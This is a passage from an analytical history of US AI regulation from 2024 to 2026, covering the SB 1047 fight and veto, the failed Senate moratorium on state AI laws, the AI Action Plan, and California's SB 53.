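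Eight California Democrats in Congress, among them Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 15 to oppose the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then opposed it too, citing their letter and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose startup Andreessen Horowitz had funded. OpenAI in turn cited Pelosi and the representatives, as the newsletter post *Lies and deception* complained. The opposition was broad, but some prominent opponents were relying on one another.

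The bill had prominent supporters too. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". In September at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it.

### Jail, open models and startups

Y Combinator made the most alarming claim in its letter, warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill did require a senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, correctly answered that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions are not perjury, which requires knowingly making a false statement under oath.

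Andreessen Horowitz made a better version of the complaint, arguing that officers would have to swear to the likely size of very uncertain harms and might fear that a prosecutor would later call an omission a lie. That could have worried executives and raised their legal costs, though a bad forecast still would not have been a crime. Wiener dropped the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division on August 15. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, explains the changes. After that, the jail claim had no basis in the bill, although existing law on filing false documents with the state still applied.

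Opponents also called the shutdown duty a "kill switch" that would end open-weight models, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The April text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gave them some reason to worry, since it covered all copies in the possession of "a person" without saying whose possession counted. The June amendments exempted derivatives outside the developer's control. In August Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that this exemption left out the covered model itself, and concluded that the duty still reached models the developer did not control. The complaint about the drafting was fair, but the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the exemption seems already to have covered downloaded copies. The final text removed the doubt by limiting the duty to models "controlled by a developer".

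The claim about startups was strongest in April, when the bill had no dollar threshold and covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, the bill would have covered cheaper and cheaper models. Wiener added the $100 million threshold by early June, before Y Combinator sent its letter.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that even young AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that several had raised that much from investors, but a startup may not spend all the money it raises on computing for a single model. The firm also treated three existing models as covered by the bill because they exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. Ordinary training had to exceed 10^26 operations, which none of the three did. The firm also wrongly claimed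 that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, when only people who met these computing thresholds counted as developers.

Opponents said that companies would leave California, and Geek News Central's *Little Tech brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) quoted a warning that losing even a few startups would hurt a state budget that depends on capital gains taxes. Wiener answered that moving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. The bill's text did not say this, and Andreessen Horowitz argued that courts would presume the law did not apply outside California. A court might have had to settle the point. Few startups would have had reason to leave anyway, since very few would have trained a covered model.

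### The problem of open weights

After the August amendments, open-weight developers still faced a problem unrelated to shutdown. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the model's derivatives would cause or materially enable critical harm, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the safeguards away with very little work. The committee's analysis cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text). It also cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the training figure. The committee recommended a strong bill, but it doubted that a developer could guarantee safety after so much fine-tuning by others.

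The committee was discussing the June text, which required "reasonable assurance". The final bill required "reasonable care", which is easier to meet, and excused developers whose models had not materially helped the wrongdoer. But a company that has published a model's weights can't watch for abuse or repair a safeguard that fails, so a cautious lawyer might well have told Meta to keep its next large model closed.

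Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made this argument on August 19, after reading the amendments. They added that the tests and standards the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped, and that the bill addressed speculative misuse when scams and nonconsensual pornography were already hurting people. *Setting the Record Straight*, the supporters' reply to the earlier congressional letter, noted that NIST had issued guidance on managing these risks in July and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. This was true, but the existence of guidance did not show that there were tests that worked.

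Supporters could say that a company should not release a model that would help someone kill thousands of people if nobody could prevent that after its release. That is a good answer for dangerous models, but for harmless ones much would have depended on whether developers could show that they were harmless, and testing methods in 2024 were too immature to guarantee that they could.

### Anthropic's letter, the votes and the veto

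In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and he adopted many of its suggestions. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". It approved of the duty to adopt a safety plan and be honest about that plan. It worried that the attorney general could still go to court before any harm occurred and that the audit rules were ambiguous. The press often listed Anthropic as a supporter, which slightly overstates what it wrote.

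The letter, signed by Dario Amodei, also blamed the bill's proponents for part of the opposition, because they had "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens until very late. This is good evidence for the weaker version of the backlash thesis, since it comes from a company that shared the advocates' fears. An early draft with a perjury provision and a vague shutdown clause gave opponents arguments that they kept using after the text improved. The early draft does not explain why the large trade groups opposed the bill throughout.

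The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly approved it 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amended version 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave an early Assembly count of 41 to 9. The counts probably differ because members can add their votes later.

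Each side had polls to cite. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, ran three in California and found majorities for the bill after describing it as a requirement for safety tests. The Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favor and 46% against after telling people about bureaucrats, large fines on small startups and companies leaving the state. Critics objected to the wording of both groups' polls. Few respondents probably knew much about the bill beyond what the pollster told them, so the results are better evidence of which descriptions appeal to voters than of support for SB 1047 itself.

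Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it selected models by cost and computing power, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

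In his veto message, Newsom disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He did not mention jail, kill switches or startups leaving. His criticism of the bill's threshold has some merit, because the $100 million minimum would have permanently excluded a cheap but dangerous model. But addressing it would require a law that also covers small developers, which is what Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had said they feared most.

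Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum expected legislators in other states to copy the bill or try something similar despite the veto, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Wiener introduced a narrower successor, SB 53, in 2025.

### "Little Tech" and Donald Trump

During the fight in California, some of the same investors were also moving into national politics. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on July 5, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) described bad government policy as the greatest threat to startups, which they called "Little Tech" to distinguish them from the big incumbents. They also renewed Horowitz's December 2023 pledge to back friendly politicians, regardless of party. In a podcast episode released on July 16, *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), they endorsed Trump. David Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for Trump in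 San Francisco in June, and Elon Musk had endorsed him on July 13.

The Republican platform, adopted that month, promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The investors welcomed this but were not solely responsible for it. In December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Trump had told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel the order, citing concerns about censorship.

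AI was only one of the investors' grievances. *The Little Tech Agenda* lists six: the treatment of blockchain companies, the prospect of similar treatment for AI, pressure on banks to drop disfavored startups, blocked acquisitions, defense purchasing that favors incumbents, and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains. Selling startups to larger companies is one of the main ways venture investors get their money back. The tax would have applied to very wealthy people whose shares had risen in value, even if they had not sold them. On the July podcast, Andreessen called the tax the final straw.

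The firm's spending also suggests that AI was not its main motive. *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) reports that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees by July 2024. Most of this went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political fund, which spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, both Democrats, in their primaries.

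Andreessen gave AI a larger role in an interview that December. He said Biden officials had told him in the spring that the government would let only a few large companies develop AI, and that this had helped convince him to back Trump. If his account is accurate, the advocates may have contributed, because some of them did think a few closely watched companies would be safer. But he gave the interview after Trump had won, so the July agenda is better evidence of his motives. In it, he and Horowitz treated AI mainly as the next industry that regulators might handle as they had handled crypto. They opposed expected rules more than existing ones, and they expected those rules largely because of the fight over crypto, which had nothing to do with AI safety.

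Investors' views on AI safety also did not reliably predict which candidate they chose. Musk, who supported SB 1047, became Trump's largest donor. Vinod Khosla, a critic of effective altruism, backed Kamala Harris.

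## The new administration and the failed moratorium on state AI laws, January to July 2025

David Sacks, the investor who had hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco, joined the new administration as special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On January 20, 2025, the day he took office, Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI, ending the duty to report very large training runs. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the replacement he signed three days later, made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy. Sacks, the president's science adviser and his national security adviser were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify actions that hindered that goal. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. The same three officials had 180 days to write an AI Action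 Plan.

The order does not mention catastrophic risk. The only standard it sets for AI systems themselves is political, that they should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump had promised in December 2023 to repeal Biden's order for much the same reason, so he would probably have repealed it even if it had contained no reporting requirement. Sacks's appointment is a clearer gain for the investors than the repeal, because it gave one of them a say in what happened to the agencies' earlier work.

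### Vance in Paris

On February 11, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris. Earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had focused on safety. Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He later said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

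Vance also repeated the capture argument, so the vice president was now saying much the same thing Andrew Ng and Marc Andreessen had said in 2023. He said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were often those who already had "an incumbent advantage". If a dominant company wants safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

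Vance named no company and did not mention effective altruism. Most of his examples concerned other disputes, such as European rules on online content and privacy, and image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. Near the end, he acknowledged that some safety concerns remained valid, according to *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025). The speech was hostile to the advocates' cause, but he seemed at least as worried about European regulators and censorship.

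More than 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on responsible AI at the summit, but the United States and Britain did not (PBS). Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance for no longer treating AI "as inherently a safety issue".

### The renamed safety institute

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards". It is unclear what limits he was removing, since the institute had never had the power to license or block a model.

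The center kept most of its functions and stayed inside NIST. It would still make voluntary agreements with AI developers, test their models for dangers to national security and help industry write voluntary standards. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He did not list AI that evades human control, the advocates' central fear, although the wording allowed the center to test for it. The center's new duties included examining rival countries' AI systems for backdoors and opposing foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American companies.

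Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that lobbies for AI safeguards, welcomed the announcement. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The group had an interest in saying so because it wanted the testing to continue, but the list of tasks mostly supports the claim. Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard, saw a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory.

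### The ban in the House bill

Trump had removed the main federal rule on advanced AI, but he could not repeal state laws. House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing them. On May 11 the Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending package. That part included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The committee approved it on May 14, according to the Center for American Progress' *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium*.

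The ban takes up only a few pages of the bill that the U.S. House of Representatives passed on May 22. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws during that time.

The bill defined an automated decision system as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces an output, such as a score or recommendation, to influence or replace a human decision. An ordinary credit score fits that definition. The law firm Goodwin, in a note to businesses titled *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), expected effects in finance, insurance, education and health care.

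The moratorium would have let states enforce criminal penalties, an exemption the House added late, according to the privacy association IAPP. States could also have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy. The drafters seem to have wanted to exempt general laws that treat AI like any comparable system as well, but they combined the two conditions. Read literally, the text exempted a general law only if its main purpose was also to make AI easier to deploy. A court might have avoided that result by holding that an ordinary fraud or civil rights law does not "regulate" AI, but states would have had to litigate the point.

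Goodwin counted existing laws in California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah among those the ban would block, along with more than 1,000 pending bills. MultiState was tracking 1,064 AI bills across all 50 states that year, according to its *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of laws already in force at nearly 100. That number better measures the immediate stakes, because most bills never become law.

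Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a list of laws she thought the ban would reach. Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, included:

- Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, due to take effect in February 2026
- California's rules on disclosing training data and labeling AI-generated content
- bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and three cities
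- the right to opt out of automated profiling, which 17 states had put into their privacy laws
- the right of victims to sue over sexually explicit deepfakes, and civil penalties for deepfakes of political candidates
- limits on state agencies' own use of AI, for example in New Hampshire and Maryland
- Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from imitation.

None of these laws was about AI causing a catastrophe. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and no other state had yet enacted a law on the safety of frontier models. The ban would also have kept Scott Wiener's new bill, SB 53, from having any effect, which opponents of SB 1047 had good reason to want. But if they were worried only about frontier safety bills, they could have asked for a much narrower ban. The House measure covered nearly everything states were doing about AI, including work on discrimination and privacy that the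 safety advocates' critics on the left had long wanted.

### What the supporters argued

The main argument for the moratorium was that companies could not cope with 50 different sets of rules. A company that sells an AI product online usually sells it in every state. If several legislatures define a "high-risk" system differently, the company has to track all the definitions or follow the strictest. The Senate Commerce Committee's Republican majority collected 11 endorsements in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, and most of them make some version of this point. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for startups, called a patchwork of state rules "a complete barrier to entry" for companies on very small budgets. The US Chamber of Commerce said that small businesses would suffer most from it.

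The constitutional argument for the moratorium was that Congress has power over interstate commerce, and that a strict rule in California can in practice govern a product sold in Texas, whose voters had no say in it. The Consumer Technology Association said a moratorium would give Congress space to write a single national framework. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defended it as a way to get regulation right rather than fast. Several groups added that the United States was in a race with China and that conflicting state rules would slow it down.

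The complaint about the patchwork of state laws has some force, especially for a small company that sells hiring or lending software. But it supports a national standard better than it supports this bill, which would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Congress would have had ten years to write federal rules but less pressure to do so, because the companies would already have had what they wanted most. The argument about China does not fit many of the laws on Cantwell's list, because a ban on rent-setting software or fake campaign videos does very little to slow a developer competing with a Chinese laboratory.

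Large companies also wanted the ban. OpenAI, Meta and Google had already argued that state rules would hamper the technology, according to Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and said that Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported it. Vance had suggested in Paris that incumbents were seeking regulation, but these companies were lobbying alongside startups to reduce it.

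### Broadband money and the Senate's budget rules

The House passed the package 215 to 214. Senate Republicans held 53 seats and could not expect to get the 60 votes that most bills need, so they used budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. The Byrd Rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if they are not mainly about the budget. A flat ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor saves federal money, so it was unlikely to qualify.

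Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal grants. Under his June 5 text, a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years to remain eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion fund for extending high-speed internet. Cruz also added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the program and later renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause".

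The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the rules, cleared this version on June 21, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025). But senators disagreed about how much money it put at risk. Cruz said only the new $500 million depended on a state's AI laws. Divided evenly, that is $10 million a state, which California could easily have given up to keep its laws. If the whole $42 billion was at risk, the average would be about $850 million, and few states with poor rural counties could have given that up.

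Cantwell said in a Senate Commerce Committee (2025) release that Cruz was holding the $42 billion "hostage". Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Axios (2025) that the administration could take back BEAD grants and restore them only to states that accepted the pause. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also thought a court would most likely read the text as covering all the BEAD money, according to their June 26 memo.

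Cruz weakened his case with talking points that said the bill stopped states that were "collecting new BEAD money" from strangling AI with "EU-style regulation", according to a Politico story that Mostly Medicaid reposted as *Senate GOP dealt major blow on megabill health care plans*. "New BEAD money" could easily mean more than the $500 million. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that AI companies were divided over threatening broadband funds. One company that liked Cruz's approach said the threat would make states more careful about imposing costly mandates.

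Senators said on June 26 that the parliamentarian had reopened her review and asked for a rewrite (Axios, *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025). The next day she allowed the provision on condition that it plainly applied only to the $500 million (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025). Cruz declared the issue settled. The ruling should have made the measure much weaker, since any state could now keep its AI laws by turning down a fairly small grant. But Arnold and Bullock (2025) found that the text released two days later still did not make that limit clear.

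### The compromise and its collapse

Cruz also needed votes, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, opposed the moratorium because it threatened laws protecting children online and laws protecting musicians, such as her own state's ELVIS Act. On June 29, she and Cruz announced a deal to shorten the pause from ten years to five. The deal would let states enforce laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, but only if the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

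Critics attacked that last condition within hours. A law against using AI to copy a singer's voice burdens AI systems almost by definition, because AI systems do the copying. A coalition of more than 130 organizations made the same point about child-safety laws, and warned that companies could use the vague wording to challenge nearly any state law in court. Its statement appears with a dozen others in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, which Cantwell's side of the Commerce Committee published. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, said the senators had written the new language without consulting it, and the Consumer Federation of America thought the changes made the provision worse.

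Free-market defenders of the compromise thought critics were misreading it. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that laws applying to everyone, such as those on civil rights, deceptive practices and product recalls, would stay in force, and that the compromise merely added specific examples to them. This was a reasonable account of what Cruz intended, but the ELVIS Act and many child-safety laws were responses to new technology, so a company could argue that they did not treat AI like everything else. A legal analysis circulated by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely lose protection, partly because of the placement of a comma.

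Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday evening. She joined Cantwell, the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. On the Senate floor she said that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes while the states had acted. "They're the ones that are protecting children in the virtual space," she said, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

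The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. If all 47 senators in the Democratic caucus voted for the amendment, it needed only four Republicans, and Blackburn, Collins and Josh Hawley had already come out against the ban. Once the ban was clearly going to lose, the remaining Republicans had little reason to go on record for an unpopular measure. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, also warned against reading the vote as a rejection of preemption. It blamed the defeat on how Cruz had written the provision to satisfy the budget rules.

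Trump signed the package on July 4 without the moratorium. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption, and Republican leaders tried again that fall through the annual defense bill.

### Who defeated it

Republican state officials probably did the most to defeat the moratorium. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states as opponents. A Republican senator can ignore a consumer group more safely than the governor of his own state and party. These officials were defending the right of states to make their own laws, whatever those laws said about AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise emphasized the collapse of support among Republicans, whose hard-line House Freedom Caucus had joined the governors in opposing the moratorium.

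Populist Republicans in the Senate had their own objections to the technology companies. Hawley had proposed licensing for AI developers in 2023, and he announced plans for an amendment to remove the moratorium before Blackburn offered hers. The music industry is important to Tennessee, and its interest in the ELVIS Act gave Blackburn a reason both to negotiate with Cruz and to walk away. Child-safety groups gave other conservatives a reason to oppose the moratorium even if they disliked regulation.

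Democrats supplied nearly all the votes opponents could count on from the start. Cantwell's staff did much of the work to explain which laws were in danger and publicize the objections. Unions wanted states to remain free to protect workers from automation, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to blocking the states when Congress had offered no comprehensive package. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) credited a coalition from across the political spectrum and the people who had called their senators.

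Safety advocates had a smaller part, and their visible contribution was mostly legal analysis. Calidas and his group publicized the threat to the whole $42 billion three days before news broke that the parliamentarian had reopened her review. Arnold and Bullock supplied a detailed version of the argument, then found the flaws in the Cruz-Blackburn text on the night it came out. This work was useful and may have affected the parliamentarian's decision, but Democratic senators were making the same argument to her directly. Private lobbying could have mattered more than any of this, but it is harder to trace.

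The safety advocates also did not win on their own issue. None of the 13 statements that Cantwell's side published against the compromise mentioned catastrophe. The one from Americans for Responsible Innovation warned about the compromise's effect on child-safety laws and the ELVIS Act. The coalition would probably have formed without the safety advocates, because governors, parents' groups and musicians all had something of their own to lose. But the Senate margins were so narrow that any group that helped expose the weakness of Sunday's compromise has some claim to have affected the outcome on Monday.

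### Whether supporters blamed the safety advocates

Almost none of the public case for the moratorium was about safety advocates. The 11 endorsements that Cruz's committee collected do not mention effective altruism, doomers or extinction. The Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, came closest to naming an opponent when it said that states "like California & Colorado shouldn't regulate AI to death". The reference to California could mean SB 1047 or its successor, but Colorado's law was about discrimination. In his talking points, Cruz blamed European-style regulation. After the deal collapsed, part of the blame in Senate floor remarks went to "outside interests", according to IAPP. That phrase could have meant almost anyone in the coalition.

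Cruz did know about the advocates. Less than a year earlier he had accused RAND of helping to write Biden's order with effective altruist money. His silence about them does not prove that they were irrelevant to him, because he may have judged that a fight over obscure philanthropists would not persuade senators worried about broadband and children. SB 1047 may also have helped persuade technology companies that a single state could threaten their business. Still, if the advocates' influence had been the main reason for the ban, at least some of its supporters would probably have said so when they argued for it. They complained about the number of state laws, very few of which safety advocates had written.

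## The AI Action Plan and the attack on Anthropic, July to October 2025

Three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. David Sacks signed it with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. Dean Ball, an adviser in the White House science office, drafted most of it, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, helped host the launch on July 23.

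The plan recommends more than 90 actions to federal agencies but does not oblige them to take any. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out in *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights* that three executive orders Trump signed alongside it do bind agencies. The orders restrict government purchases of "biased" AI models, speed up permits for data centers and promote exports of American AI.

### What the opponents of regulation got

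The first of the AI Action Plan's 30 policy sections is about removing regulation. The plan complained that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", an objection more to what might have come next than to the reporting duty itself. It recommended that agencies find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI. It also called for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had opened under Biden, in case any of them burdened AI too much. The introduction quoted Vance's remark in Paris that heavy regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents".

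The plan also brought back part of the moratorium, as both IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* and *Trump ai action plan explainer* noted. Agencies awarding discretionary AI-related funding would consider each state's "AI regulatory climate", and would limit the funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. This was much weaker than the House bill because it suspended no state law. The signatories added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". But they defined neither "prudent" nor "burdensome", so a governor could not easily tell which laws might cost the state a grant.

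Under the plan, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. If it found that they did, it might try to preempt them by regulation, without a new vote in Congress. This was unlikely to succeed, because the act covers telephones, broadcasting and similar services, and it is hard to see how a law on testing AI models would interfere with the FCC's duties.

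The AI Action Plan was very favorable to developers of open-weight models. It says that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government should encourage open models because startups and researchers need them and because they could become global standards. The section on open models does not discuss the removal of safeguards, which had been a sticking point in the debate over SB 1047.

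### What the safety advocates got

The AI Action Plan also contains much that safety advocates had wanted for years. It says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommends a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder. The program would work on interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given output), on ways to control AI systems, and on making them harder to trick. The plan argues that the military needs this research because commanders cannot rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake.

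Under the AI Action Plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The government would recruit leading AI researchers for this work. It would look into features that reveal an advanced chip's location, so officials could tell whether smugglers had taken it to China. It would also add export controls on parts for chip-making machines.

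The plan's strictest recommendation is probably on biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer is legitimate. Under the plan, any institution with federal research funding would have to buy from companies that make both checks, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This duty falls on laboratories, while AI developers would work with the government on testing as partners. The plan would not require developers to report or disclose anything about their models.

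The White House collected praise for the AI Action Plan from the chip designer Arm, the software company Box and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, in a statement archived by the American Presidency Project. Anthropic welcomed the plan's approach to safety testing and said many recommendations matched its own suggestions from March, but it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, objected to the continued reliance on voluntary commitments and said that "Big Tech promises alone are simply not enough".

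Most of the plan concerns electricity, factories, scientific data, job training and the government's own use of AI, so "backlash document" is a poor description of it as a whole. It does not mention effective altruism, doomers or extinction. Its clearest ideological demand was that NIST remove misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its guidance on AI risk. Those subjects mattered much more to the safety advocates' critics on the left than to the advocates. The section on red tape and the decision not to replace Biden's reporting requirement do fit the description. But the administration also proposed to fund much of the advocates' research agenda, which it probably would not have done if it had mainly wanted to punish them.

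### SB 53

California, by contrast, enacted an AI safety law two months later. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom had asked a working group for advice on regulating frontier models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist whom Nancy Pelosi had cited against the bill. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, and Scott Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow much of its advice. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

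The enacted text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the same developer. The heavier duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer has to:

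- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must report serious incidents, respect the law's whistleblower protections, and publish a short notice for each model with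 basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models over 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable care" to prevent critical harm | The developer's own published plan |
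| Release of dangerous models | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No general prohibition |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

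Wiener weakened the bill further in its last weeks to meet objections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes, which included removing audits planned for 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm.

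SB 53 did not fix the flaw that Newsom had emphasized when he vetoed SB 1047, which he said might miss small but dangerous models. Like SB 1047, it selects models by computing power, and it also exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. Newsom's own working group had cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. He probably signed SB 53 mainly because it required so much less than SB 1047.

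A company's duties under SB 53 are only as strict as the plan it writes. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its plan called for. OpenAI answered that the plan did not require them, because the model had not shown that it could work on its own over long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also admitted it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies. The law was probably meant to produce disputes like this, since before 2026 nobody could have sued OpenAI for ignoring its own safety plan. But only the state attorney general can sue, and cases will be hard to win against a company that interprets its own vague wording generously.

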